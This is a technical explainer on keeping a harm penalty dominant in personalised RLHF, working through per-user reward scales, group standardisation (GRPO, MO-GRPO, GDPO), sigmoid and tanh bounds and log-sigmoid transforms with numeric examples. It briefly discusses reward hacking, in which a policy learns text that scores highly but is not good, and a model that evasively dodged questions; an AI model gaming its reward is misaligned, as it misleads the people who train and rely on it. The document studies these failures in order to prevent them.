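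Azar and colleagues list this kind of generalisation, from the collected comparisons to whatever the policy writes, as one of two approximations that RLHF depends on. Policy training makes this generalisation especially difficult because it favours the highest-scoring responses, which may be very different from anything the user has seen. Cai and colleagues add that narrow personal feedback makes a reward model easier to exploit in this way.

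The best Bradley-Terry model that Wang and colleagues built, a large reward model, scored RewardBench responses from −33.50 to 2.654, while models trained to predict helpfulness ratings from 0 to 4 typically gave scores within those limits. Because the Bradley-Terry scores cover many prompts, part of their spread may come from harmless prompt-specific shifts. The team had also scaled up the changes that training made to the model's parameters by a factor of 1.52 to improve accuracy, which may have widened the range further. The training data contained no unsafe content, yet the model scored the right response higher in 95.1% of the safety comparisons, so extrapolation can evidently rank responses correctly even if it distorts the gaps between their scores.

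### Measuring the scale for each user

A builder can check for unequal scales before training any policy:

1. Collect a few hundred prompts with two fixed responses each, and use the same pairs for every user. Most should be ordinary, but some should set a harmful response against a safe one.
2. Score both responses with each user's personal reward and subtract. The subtraction removes any prompt-specific shift.
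3. For each user, record the median, 95th percentile and 99th percentile of the gap's absolute size on the ordinary pairs. On the harmful-safe pairs, keep the sign and compare each preference gap with λ times the harm gap.
4. Set aside some of the user's real choices and find the number a for which σ(a · gap) predicts them best. A value of 1 means that the gaps are the right size on average. If the model gives gaps of 5 on pairs where the user picks the preferred response only 90% of the time, a is 0.44, and the gaps are more than twice too large.

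Every percentile would differ by a factor of 12 between A and B, which suggests a difference in overall scale. Another user might have an ordinary median but an extreme 99th percentile, which suggests extrapolation on a few unusual pairs. Dividing all of that user's rewards by the median would leave those pairs just as extreme relative to the rest.

The calibration in step 4 needs more data than most users supply. Builders can pool the held-out choices of users with similar median gaps, but this can hide an individual whose rewards are badly inflated. Even a well-calibrated model can still give very large gaps to a user who chooses consistently, because calibration tests the predicted choices, not how strongly the user feels about them.

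Calibration is least informative for the largest gaps. A user with a true gap of 5 has about an even chance of choosing the same way 100 times in a row, so 100 unanimous held-out choices can't distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 12. They show only that the gap is at least 3.5, at 95% confidence. Yet in the earlier example, a gap of 5 produced a mostly safe policy and a gap of 12 produced a mostly harmful one.

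## Choosing a normalisation

If user B's rewards are 12 times larger than user A's, a builder will probably want to normalise them by rescaling them to a common size before subtracting the penalty. The builder can divide every reward by the largest one in the population, divide each user's rewards by that user's mean, standardise each user's rewards, or standardise scores within the group of responses sampled for one prompt. For safety, the normalisation has to keep the margin (λ · harm gap minus the preference gap) positive.

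### Dividing by a maximum or a mean

Dividing everyone's rewards by the same number M doesn't change the size of A's rewards relative to B's. It has the same effect on the ranking of responses as multiplying the penalty weight by M.

Suppose M is 12, the largest preference gap that any user shows on a set of calibration pairs. Dividing the rewards by M reduces B's gap on the diet question from 12 to 1, which the penalty of 5 easily outweighs, but it also reduces A's gap from 1 to 0.08. Between two equally safe responses, A's preference now multiplies the odds by 1.09 instead of 2.7, so A gets almost no personalisation. The builder can restore it by dividing β by 12 too, but that gives the same policy as leaving the rewards unscaled and raising λ to 60.

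M also depends on a single extreme value. If the reward model extrapolates badly on one pair and gives it a gap of 120, everyone's rewards shrink another tenfold. A response written after the calibration can still exceed M. M should be the largest gap rather than the largest raw reward, because raw rewards have an arbitrary zero point. For example, the HelpSteer2-Preference model described earlier gave scores from −33.50 to 2.654, and dividing those by their maximum would leave a range of −12.6 to 1.

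Poddar and colleagues trained policies in a simulated maze, where an agent had to reach whichever goal a given user preferred. They compared raw rewards, rewards divided by the largest reward for any user, rewards divided by the user's mean over a sample of positions, and win rates against a fixed set of positions. Policies trained on win rates reached the right goal most often. Dividing by the mean gave highly biased reward estimates, which the team calls "catastrophic" for the method. In another task, where a robot arm moved a box, dividing by the maximum did about as well as using win rates. Neither task had a harm penalty, so these results concern how well one policy can serve many users.

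The team doesn't explain where the bias came from, but the arbitrary zero point of the rewards is a likely cause. For example, a user who mildly prefers the safe response might have a reward of 0.4 for it and −0.6 for the harmful one. The mean is −0.1, and dividing by it gives −4 for the safe response and 6 for the harmful one. The gap between them (harmful minus safe) changes from −1 to 10, so a penalty of 5 is too small to offset it. If the reward model had added 1 to both rewards, the user's predicted choices would be the same, but the mean would be 0.9 and the gap after division would be about −1.1.

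Dividing rewards by their mean reverses the user's preferences if the mean is negative, and inflates them without limit as the mean approaches zero. Builders often centre rewards near zero for other reasons, which makes the mean a poor divisor. This method is suitable only if the rewards are all positive and measured on a scale with a true zero.

### Standardising each user's rewards

Standardising subtracts the user's mean, which removes the arbitrary shift, and then divides by the user's standard deviation. The builder should subtract the mean separately for each prompt, or the prompt-specific shifts will inflate the standard deviation and shrink the user's real preferences.

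If B's rewards are 12 times A's, B's standard deviation is also 12 times A's, so standardising makes their rewards identical. In the everyday comparisons from the previous section, A's two answers were 0.3 apart and B's were 3.6 apart. Each answer is half that distance from its pair's average, so the standard deviations are 0.15 and 1.8. The diet question's preference gap is then 1/0.15 = 6.7 standard deviations for A and 12/1.8 = 6.7 for B.

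After standardising, with λ still at 5, the trained policy gives each user the harmful response about 5% of the time. This is down from 92% for B but up from 0.02% for A. The old weight was set in raw reward units, so a builder who standardises has to set it again. To keep the harmful response below one in a thousand, the earlier formula gives a weight of 9.0 for both users, compared with 3.3 for A and 14.3 for B on raw rewards. The main benefit of standardising is that a single weight can now suit both users.

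It doesn't limit how extreme one response can be, however. Suppose that N − 1 of a user's calibration responses score 0 and the last scores h. The mean is h/N and the standard deviation is h·√(N − 1)/N, so the standardised score of the unusual response is

(h − h/N) / (h·√(N − 1)/N) = √(N − 1)

The size of h cancels out. With 100 responses the outlier can reach 9.9 standard deviations, and with 1,000 it can reach 31.6. At λ = 5 and a harm gap of 1, a calibration set of only 24 responses can contain an outlier large enough to outweigh the penalty. This limit does not apply to responses that the policy writes after the builder has fixed the mean and standard deviation.

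Standardising also causes problems for users who hardly care which answer they get. Such a user's rewards might have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the reward model puts the harmful response 0.3 ahead, this user would choose it only 57% of the time, and the 0.3 may well be an estimation error. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap into 6, so near-indifference counts as a strong preference because the gap is measured relative to the user's own small spread.

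Setting a minimum divisor fixes most of this. With a minimum of 0.15, the same user's gap is 2. The builder could also blend the user's standard deviation with that of similar users. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) does something comparable with the mean, building each user's baseline from similar users' rewards and the user's own history. Changing only the baseline wouldn't help here, since it shifts the scores of the safe and harmful responses by the same amount.

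### Standardising within a group of responses

In GRPO, a response's standardised total reward is called its advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and responses with negative advantages less likely.

A group of four responses for user B might have personal rewards of 0, 2, 10 and 12. The last two are harmful, so the harm scores are 0, 0, 1 and 1. With λ = 5, the totals are 0, 2, 5 and 7. Their mean is 3.5 and their standard deviation is 2.69, so the harmful responses get positive advantages and the safe ones get negative advantages.

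User A has the same tastes but personal rewards of 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1. The totals are then 0, 0.17, −4.17 and −4, so GRPO instead pushes A's policy toward the first two responses and away from the last two.

The alternative is to standardise the personal rewards and the harm scores separately, then combine them with a weight w:

advantage = z(r_u) − w · z(c)

Here z is a score's distance from the group average in standard deviations. B's personal rewards have a standard deviation of 5.1 and become −1.18, −0.78, 0.78 and 1.18. A's become the same four numbers. The harm scores become −1, −1, 1 and 1.

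| Response | Summed first, user B | Summed first, user A | Separate, w = 5 (both users) | Separate, w = 1 (both users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, least liked | −1.30 | 0.96 | 3.82 | −0.18 |
| Safe, more liked | −0.56 | 1.04 | 4.22 | 0.22 |
| Harmful, liked | 0.56 | −1.04 | −4.22 | −0.22 |
| Harmful, most liked | 1.30 | −0.96 | −3.82 | 0.18 |

With w = 5, both safe responses score well above both harmful ones. With w = 1, the two terms nearly cancel and the order becomes safe, harmful, safe, harmful, so training would make the better-liked harmful response more likely. Equal variance gives safety and preference equal influence, so safety does not take priority.

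*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives another reason not to sum the terms before standardising them. Summed terms share one divisor, so changing the weight on one also changes how much the others contribute. Raising λ from 5 to 60 for B's group does put the harmful responses last, but it also reduces the difference in advantage between the two safe responses from 0.74 to 0.08. Standardising each term separately keeps that difference at 0.39 for any w.

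### What the experiments found

Ichihara and colleagues propose MO-GRPO, which standardises each reward separately and adds the results with equal weights. They prove that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the order of the advantages, which is why A and B are alike in the table. If K rewards are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, or 0.71 for two rewards.

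The team's simplest test was a choice among 50 options with three rewards whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. In the English-to-Japanese translation task described earlier, where GRPO had sacrificed accuracy for readability, MO-GRPO kept or improved accuracy for all three models. A judge model preferred MO-GRPO's translations over those of the original model 69% to 89% of the time, compared with 36% to 66% for GRPO's.

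Translation into Chinese showed a clearer failure. Before training, one of the models produced non-Chinese text 14.7% of the time. GRPO raised this to 68.7%, apparently because text in another language scored as easier to read, while MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. A fixed penalty also worked. When the team gave all non-Chinese text a difficulty score of 10, on a measure where the models averaged between −2.4 and −3.2, the rate under GRPO fell to 1.2%. A fixed penalty can evidently work when it is far larger than any possible gain in the competing reward, and here the team knew roughly how large that reward could get.

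Ichihara's instruction-following experiment is the closest match to the w = 1 column. One reward favoured long answers and the other favoured answers near a reference length. With MO-GRPO, one model's score on the first reward rose only from 5.26 to 5.28, and its score on the second stayed at 0.42. The team considers this the right outcome when both rewards matter. If one reward were a harm penalty, though, the model would stay about as harmful as before training. The team acknowledges that equal weights can be a problem for "safety vs. style" and suggests adding weights, but did not test this.

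The MO-GRPO team also tried fixing each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance, using an older translation dataset. This avoided the imbalance almost as well as MO-GRPO did, so a sensible scale seems to matter more than recalculating it for every group. But the statistics differed between kinds of text, which the team warns can make learning unstable. A builder who standardises each user's reward on everyday questions will probably see a similar mismatch on medical or legal ones.

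*GDPO* also standardises each reward within the group, then standardises the combined advantages over the whole training batch, which keeps their size stable when a builder adds more rewards. *GDPO* argues that summing the rewards first discards information. With two samples, GRPO always gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 unless the totals are equal. A harmful response therefore gets the same advantage whether its total is higher than a safe response's by 0.01 or by 10.

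In the GDPO team's tool-calling experiments, standardising each reward separately raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 32.8%, from 30.2% with GRPO. Its rate of correctly formatted output rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. Keeping GRPO but leaving out its division by the standard deviation reduced that rate to 0%. On a set of competition maths problems, separate standardisation raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.1% and reduced its share of answers over the length limit from 2.1% to 0.2%.

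These gains are modest, and the team's experiments with weights are less encouraging. Keeping answers short was much easier to learn than getting them right. With either method, lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers ran over the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Separate standardisation therefore doesn't stop a model from concentrating on the easier objective.

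### How large the weight must be

Within a single group, it is at least possible to calculate a weight that always puts safe responses above harmful ones. Standardised scores have an average of zero and their squares add up to G, the number of responses in the group. For any two of them,

(z_i − z_j)² ≤ 2(z_i² + z_j²) ≤ 2G

so they can differ by at most √(2G). That is 2.8 for a group of 4, 4 for a group of 8 and 5.7 for a group of 16, no matter how extreme the raw rewards were.

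Now suppose the harm score is a yes/no label. If a fraction p of the group is harmful, the label's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), and the standardised harm gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)). This is smallest when half the group is harmful, and then it equals 2. The penalty therefore always wins if 2w is greater than √(2G), that is, if

w > √(G/2)

The weight must exceed 1.4 for groups of 4, 2 for groups of 8, 2.8 for groups of 16 and 5.7 for groups of 64. Some software divides by G − 1 instead of G when calculating a standard deviation, but this changes both gaps by the same factor, so the required weight stays the same. The builder knows G in advance and doesn't need to estimate any user's reward scale.

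This result concerns only the order of the responses. A harmful response can rank below a safe one and still have a positive advantage. Suppose three of the four responses in a group are harmful, and the user likes one of those three far more than the other responses in the group, which they like equally. With w = 1.5, the safe response gets an advantage of 2.02 and the favourite harmful one gets 0.87, so training makes both more likely and the other two less likely. To give every harmful response a negative advantage whenever the group contains a safe one, w must exceed G − 1. For a group of 16, that means a weight above 15 instead of 2.8.

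Weights that large may be hard to train with. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports on a control task, not a language model, in which the policy had to meet a constraint at the end of each run. Raising the penalty weight from 100 to 350 increased the success rate from 39.8% to 79.7%, but at 1,000 the rate fell to 49.2%, which the paper attributes to erratic training updates. Adding a yes/no term about as large as one standard deviation of the advantages also made the policy collapse, while a term half that size worked. Each setting had only one random seed, and the numbers should not be applied to chatbots. Still, the results are a reason to start near √(G/2) and increase the weight only if tests show that harmful responses persist.

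### Where the harm term fails

The √(G/2) rule depends on yes/no labels. With graded harm scores, one extremely harmful response can raise the average so much that a less harmful one earns a bonus instead of a penalty. If the last response in the earlier group of four had a harm score of 10 instead of 1, the average would be 2.75, and the third response, with a score of 1, would earn a bonus. Even with w = 5, its advantage would be 2.87, the highest in the group, compared with 2.09 and 2.48 for the two safe responses.

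Graded scores also cause trouble when every response is safe. The harm model will still give the responses slightly different scores, and standardising gives those small differences the same spread as large ones. With a weight of 5, noise in the harm model would then override the user's preferences, even on a harmless topic like spreadsheets. A yes/no label avoids this because the harm term is zero when all the labels are the same. Only the personal reward then affects the result, which is what the builder wants when every response is safe.

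If every response in a group is harmful, the harm term is also zero, and training reinforces whichever harmful response the user likes most. Summing the terms before normalising has the same flaw, because subtracting an equal penalty from every response leaves the differences between them unchanged. The flaw is worst for the users who most need the penalty. A policy that gives B the harmful response 92% of the time will produce a group of eight harmful responses 51% of the time.

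A baseline from outside the group would help. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each response with all past rewards for the same type of user preference. The aim is fairness between users, because some preferences, such as a taste for concise answers, are easier to satisfy than others. A builder could treat the harm score the same way, so that every response in an entirely harmful group would count as worse than usual, provided the record included enough safe responses.

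*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) standardises its safety reward separately, using the whole training batch instead of one group. The system recommends films and games to people with particular sensitivities, such as a phobia of needles. It has separate rewards for relevance, safety and producing the right number of recommendations. The safety reward includes a multiplier, λ_safe, meant to control the size of the penalty. But dividing by the standard deviation cancels it almost exactly, so only the weight applied afterwards affects the penalty's size.

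The paper gives two values for that weight. One appendix sets it to 0.1, with a relevance weight of 30, and another gives a default of 1. As the weight rose from 0.5 to 1 to 2 in a test, the share of unsafe items among the top ten film recommendations fell from 1.10% to 0.87% to 0.60%, with little loss of relevance. Most of the improvement in safety came earlier, from supervised training on examples with the unsafe items removed. For the same model and the top five recommendations, that stage cut violations from 21.8% to 2.2%, and reinforcement learning then cut them to 1.2%. Hao's team did not test a version that summed the rewards before standardising them, so the results don't isolate the effect of separate standardisation.

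Standardising over the batch suits their relevance reward because it is 0 or 1 for every user. With learned personal rewards, it would divide both users' rewards by the same number, leaving B's 12 times as large as A's. A builder could instead standardise the personal reward within each group and the yes/no harm label over the batch. The standardised harm gap would still be at least 2, so a weight above √(G/2) would keep safe responses ahead, and an entirely harmful group would now be penalised. The gap would also grow as harmful responses became rarer, reaching about 10 when they made up 1% of the batch. This strengthens the penalty but makes the rare updates that contain a harmful response very large, so the builder may have to cap them.

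## Bounding the personal reward

Standardising puts users on a common scale, but one response can still score so far above the rest that its personal reward outweighs the penalty. A builder can rule this out by passing each personal reward through a function whose output stays within a fixed interval. The interval's width caps the difference between any two personal rewards, which the Bradley-Terry model leaves unlimited, and determines how large the penalty weight has to be.

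### One weight for every user

Call the width of the interval B, and suppose that a clearly harmful response always has a harm score at least δ above that of a safe one. For any user and any such pair of responses, the preference gap is at most B, while the penalty costs the harmful response at least λ·δ more than the safe one. The safe response therefore always has the higher combined score if

λ > B / δ

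If personal rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the harm gap is at least 1, any penalty weight above 1 prevents personal preferences from outweighing the harmlessness penalty. The proof requires no information about the user. It holds for a user with only three recorded choices that all agree, and for a reward model that extrapolates badly on an unfamiliar prompt, because every score is kept between 0 and 1.

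Lin and Brown's bound for a single response is a special case, with B equal to twice the largest personal reward. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reaches the same figure and also shows that, conversely, no fixed penalty guarantees a permitted choice if an agent's own values can vary independently without bound. A builder who wants to keep λ fixed and still promise that safety takes priority therefore needs some kind of bound.

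The builder also has to choose δ. Learned harm scores are continuous, so some pairs of responses will differ by almost nothing. One solution is to call a response safe if its harm score is at most 0 and clearly harmful if it is at least 1, which makes δ equal to 1. The guarantee doesn't cover responses in between, where a strong preference can still outweigh the penalty. Narrowing that band to 0.5 doubles the required weight. And if the harm model gives a dangerous answer a score of −0.5, the answer counts as safe, and no penalty weight can correct that mistake.

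The inequality applies to a single response. Over several steps, personal reward can build up before any harm occurs. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, work out the penalty for this case. They assume that once a violation has become unavoidable, it happens within H steps, and that the agent then pays C at every later step:

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

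The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, C must exceed 0.106 per step. This adds up to a discounted penalty of about 10.6 from the moment of the violation. The total is roughly ten times the width of the reward range because the agent can collect ten steps of reward first.

Thomas and his co-authors tested this on simulated robots. Their algorithm records the lowest and highest rewards seen so far and updates C after every episode, rather than imposing a bound on the reward. That suits a reward for moving forward, which can't suddenly become 30 times larger, but a personal reward can, so the highest value so far is a poor guide to the next one.

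### Why β needs retuning

A trained policy gives every response some probability, so a harmful one remains possible even when it ranks last. The earlier formula for the odds now has a worst case that holds for every user:

odds of harmful to safe ≤ reference odds · exp( (B − λ·δ) / β )

This holds for all the harmful responses together against all the safe ones, because every harmful response scores at least λ·δ − B below every safe one. With reference odds of 1 to 99, B = 1, δ = 1, λ = 5 and β = 1, the probability of harm is at most about one in 5,400 for any user, which was user A's figure in the earlier example.

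*Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which describes an emotional-support chatbot, shows that the probability of a safe strategy approaches 1 as the penalty grows, again provided that future value is bounded. The paper presents this result as motivation for its reward, not as a guarantee, because real penalties are finite and training involves some random exploration.

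Leaving β at 1 would make the system safe but barely personal. With the reward bounded, a preference gap cannot exceed 1, so the strongest preference between two equally safe answers multiplies the odds by at most 2.7. The logistic function σ, used below as the bound, also shrinks small gaps to about a quarter of their size, because its slope at the centre is 1/4.

The table below uses σ as the bound for users A and B, with the same reference odds and harm gap as before. It assumes σ is centred midway between the two answers. The raw gaps are 0.3 for A and 3.6 for B on everyday questions, and 1 for A and 12 for B on the diet question.

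| | Raw reward, λ = 5, β = 1 | Sigmoid, λ = 2, β = 1 | Sigmoid, λ = 2, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's everyday preference multiplies the odds by | 1.35 | 1.08 | 1.45 |
| B's everyday preference multiplies the odds by | 37 | 2.0 | 36 |
| Chance of the harmful diet for A | 0.02% | 0.17% | 0.0002% |
| Chance of the harmful diet for B | 92% | 0.37% | 0.007% |

Cutting β to 0.2 restores the everyday personalisation for both users almost exactly. It also makes the harmful diet rarer, but only because λ is above B/δ. With λ = 0.8, the same cut would raise the worst-case probability from 1.2% to 2.7%, and a β of 0.05 would raise it to 36%. The builder should therefore set λ first and lower β afterwards.

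Wang, Nagpal and colleagues had to adjust the KL strength when they transformed the rewards. They used strengths from about 0.09 to 0.29 with raw rewards and from about 0.02 to 0.14 with transformed ones to move a model trained for helpfulness equally far from its starting point.

### Clipping and the sigmoid

The simplest bound is a hard clip. The builder subtracts a reference reward r_ref, then replaces anything above b with b and anything below −b with −b, so that B = 2b. The drawback is that clipping can create ties. If b is 3 and three safe answers have centred rewards of 4, 7 and 12, all three are clipped to 3, and the personal reward no longer steers training toward the one that suits the user best.

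A sigmoid flattens out gradually and never creates an exact tie. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, call their version Preference As Reward:

reward = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref) )

Here y_ref is a response from the reference policy, and the builder can average the result over several of them. The output is the Bradley-Terry probability of preferring the new response to the reference one, so it lies between 0 and 1. (The next section takes up rewards that compare a response with a whole pool in this way.)

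The interval has a width of 1 whatever the reference response is, so a badly chosen reference doesn't affect the priority of safety. But it can ruin personalisation. For example, if a prompt-specific shift adds 100 to both rewards and the builder doesn't subtract a reference, both responses score almost exactly 1 and the preference between them disappears. In Fu's experiments, centred functions consistently outperformed uncentred ones, and a single reference response worked about as well as ten.

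The team was trying to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy learns to produce text that scores highly but isn't good. They trained Gemma2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on about 33,000 prompts with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their reward model picked the better response in about 70% of test pairs. A separate language model compared answers from before and after reinforcement learning on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, and scored both versions of the model on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

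| Treatment of the reward | AlpacaEval win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50% | 4.6 |
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Standardised with running statistics | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| Clipped to one running standard deviation either side of the running mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
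| Sigmoid, centred | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Clipping the reward did as badly as leaving it alone. The limits moved with the running mean and standard deviation, so the ceiling could rise as the policy found higher-scoring text, which may be why clipping failed. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking. Moving limits are a problem for personal rewards in any case, because an interval of two standard deviations is 12 times wider for user B than for user A, so the builder doesn't get a common bound B.

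These experiments show that a model can learn well from a bounded reward and that unbounded rewards can badly harm its training. Because they used one reward and no harm penalty, they don't show that safety keeps priority. The benefit of bounding also depended on the set-up. With Qwen3-4B-Base trained by GRPO, the raw reward ended slightly ahead of the bounded one, with a win rate of about 84% against 81%. Fu and colleagues say that the sigmoid stopped later checkpoints in a training run from getting worse but did little to improve the best one. To check the automatic judge used in their later experiments, two of the authors judged 200 examples themselves. Their win rates for the trained model were 70% and 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%.

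They compared the reward model's predicted preference for the new response with the win rate that a judge model gave it. The two were correlated up to a predicted preference of about 0.8, and more weakly correlated above it. A sigmoid bound compresses this upper range most, so much of the difference it removes may be noise.

### Standardising, then applying tanh

Scores can also be normalised before they are bounded. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, train software agents using standardised scores passed through tanh, a sigmoid rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The agent makes several attempts to fix a bug, and automated tests mark each attempt as a pass (1) or a fail (0). On hard tasks, the attempts often all fail, which leaves nothing to learn from. The team therefore has the model compare pairs of its own attempts, using only pairs with the same test result,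 and fits Bradley-Terry scores to its judgements.

They then convert these scores into a small bonus or deduction:

1. Standardise the scores among attempts at the same task with the same test result.
2. Set scores within 0.5 standard deviations of the average to zero, and pass what remains of the others through tanh.
3. Centre the non-zero results and divide them by the largest in absolute value, so that they lie between −1 and 1.
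4. Multiply by an amplitude, a1 for passing attempts and a0 for failing ones, and add the result to the test score.

A passing attempt gets at least 1 − a1 and a failing one at most a0, so every pass outranks every fail if a0 + a1 < 1. This is the B/δ condition with the test result in place of the harm label, but it's slightly more flexible. A builder can set separate limits on how far the personal reward raises a harmful response and how far it lowers a safe one, because only the sum of the two limits matters. Giving harmful responses a small amplitude leaves more room for preferences among the safe ones.

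After 400 training steps, Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, compared with 32.1% for training on test results alone. A 32-billion-parameter model gained 1.1 points. These gains are small compared with the spread of 0.5 to 1.7 points between evaluation runs, but random bonuses of the same size gave no improvement. The ordering of passes and fails follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on these results.

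If a builder applies step 3 to personal rewards, near-indifference again counts as a strong preference. With only two responses, the resulting rewards are always −1 and 1, however close the original scores were. Safety would still come first, but the personalisation would be based on noise. Leaving out step 3 and using the minimum divisor described earlier avoids most of this problem.

### The log-sigmoid

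Wang, Nagpal and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of the sigmoid for each reward before adding:

u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

A response counts as good on a property if judges would prefer it to a reference response. The sigmoid is then the probability that the response is good. Adding the logarithms of two probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so if judgements of the two properties are independent, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on both.

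The transformation breaks the tie described earlier between a response with win rates of 90% on both helpfulness and harmlessness and one with 99% on helpfulness and 45% on harmlessness. The products of these probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 training now favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. The transformation also gives little reward for improving a response that already beats the reference almost every time. Raising its chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% makes training favor it by a factor of only 1.01, instead of 10.

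The team tested the transformed sum on public data about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a small PaLM 2 model as the policy and 220-million-parameter reward models. They compared it with the best of nine weighted sums of the raw rewards. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed sum won more often at every distance from the starting model, in both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling with up to 191 samples. Best-of-n sampling doesn't depend on how well training goes, so the gain there must come from the way the rewards are combined.

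The choice of reference also matters. For harmlessness, the team used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they used a high percentile of the starting model's responses, because a low reference makes the reward flatten out before the model has learned much.

### A cap on liking is not enough

The log-sigmoid never rises above zero, which limits how much a user's enthusiasm can add, but it is almost a straight line below the reference, so a user's dislike can subtract any amount. This is a serious gap because people often dislike the safe response. Refusals had the largest negative effect of any feature in the LMArena votes described earlier.

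Suppose that a user's centred personal reward is −10 for a refusal and +10 for a harmful answer, and that the centred harmlessness rewards are 0 and −6. The totals are

refusal: log σ(−10) + log σ(0) = −10.0 − 0.7 = −10.7

harmful answer: log σ(10) + log σ(−6) = 0.0 − 6.0 = −6.0

and the harmful answer wins. In terms of probabilities, the refusal has about one chance in 22,000 of pleasing the user, while the harmful answer has about one chance in 400 of passing as harmless. Neither response is at all likely to be good on both counts, and the formula picks the less unlikely one. It does what Wang's team designed it to do, which is to balance two properties of equal standing. Priority of safety is a different requirement.

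Maura-Rivero and colleagues' transformation has the same gap. They borrow from the Inada conditions, which economists use to describe goods that are vital when scarce and add little when plentiful. Their version leaves a reward of τ at zero and treats the two sides differently:

above τ: log(r − τ + 1)

below τ: s · (r − τ)

A slope s greater than 1 makes shortfalls count for more than they did before. Above the threshold the logarithm grows ever more slowly, but it has no maximum. (The general formula includes a curvature setting, and values above 1 would create one.)

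They applied this only to the harmlessness reward. Both the policy and the reward models were 2-billion-parameter Gemma models. With τ = 0 and s = 2, a larger judge model rated the result more harmless than that of ordinary summing in 75% of untied comparisons, although 55% of all comparisons were ties. Helpfulness was about level, at 52%. When the team reduced s to 1, the model won only 7% of the untied helpfulness comparisons because it dodged so many questions. This is hard to explain, since a gentler penalty should make a model less evasive. The team acknowledges that the method is sensitive to its settings.

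In a personalised system, doubling the slope has roughly the same effect as doubling λ for harmful responses. This helps until a stronger preference outweighs the harm term. The table applies each combination to the same user, with a weight of 1 on the harm term.

| Personal reward | Harmlessness reward | Total for the refusal | Total for the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Raw | −10 | 4 |
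| Log-sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | −10.7 | −6.0 |
| Raw | Inada-inspired | −10 | −2 |
| Inada-inspired | Inada-inspired | −20 | −9.6 |
| Clipped to between −1 and 1 | Raw | −1 | −5 |
| Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid | −0.7 | −5.0 |

The refusal wins only in the last two rows, where the personal reward is bounded above and below. The harm term can go without a lower bound, since lower values only reduce the total reward of harmful responses. If very large penalties destabilise training, a builder can add a lower bound, as long as it is below the value at which a response counts as clearly harmful.

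Flattening the harmless end of the harm term takes more care. If the log-sigmoid were centred six units too low, so that the refusal scored 6 and the harmful answer 0, the gap between their transformed scores would shrink from 5.3 to 0.7, too little to outweigh a personal reward with a width of 1. Using a refusal as the reference, as Wang's team did, keeps harmful answers on the steep part of the curve.

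One way to make the log-sigmoid work for the personal reward as well is to use the refusal itself as the reference. The refusal then always scores −0.7 and no answer can score above zero, so a harmful answer can gain at most 0.7 over refusing. But most helpful answers would lie far up the flat part of the curve, where good and excellent answers get nearly the same reward, which weakens personalisation. The sigmoid has the same problem when the reference is this low.

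### When a strong preference is legitimate

One objection to a bound is that some people have intense needs that have nothing to do with harm. Someone whose screen reader garbles tables needs plain text, but a bound treats this user much like a person who finds tables a bit ugly and rejects them every time.

Bounding compresses the differences between safe responses but keeps their order. A sigmoid is strictly increasing, so the plain-text answer still scores higher than the table. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order, so bounding doesn't change which response the user gets when the candidates have equal harm scores. The compressed differences also weren't a reliable measure of need, since Bradley-Terry gaps reflect how consistently people choose one response over another.

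In a trained policy, however, the size of the gap does matter. Suppose that the plain-text answer has a centred reward of 0 and the table has −8, and that the reference policy produces both equally often. With raw rewards and β = 1, the user gets the table about once in 3,000 answers. With the sigmoid and β = 0.2, the user gets it about once in 13. Near the top of the range, if the reference policy produces two answers with centred rewards of 4 and 6 equally often, the trained policy gives the higher-reward answer 7.4 times as often as the other in the first system and 1.08 times as often in the second.

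Lowering β further makes up for much of this. At β = 0.1 the table appears about once in 150 answers, and at 0.05 once in 22,000. Safety still takes priority, because the B/δ condition doesn't involve β. But a lower β also moves the policy further from the reference and lets it exploit more of the reward model's errors. A builder could also let users state hard requirements directly, such as "no tables", instead of trying to infer them from choices.

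Small differences near the bounds are also easy to overturn. The answers at 4 and 6 are only 0.016 apart after the sigmoid, so with λ = 2 a harm-score difference of 0.008 reverses them, even if both are safe. The harm model isn't nearly that precise. To keep the user's ranking of safe answers, the builder can raise every harm score below the safe threshold to the threshold. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the distance from the threshold to the clearly harmful region.

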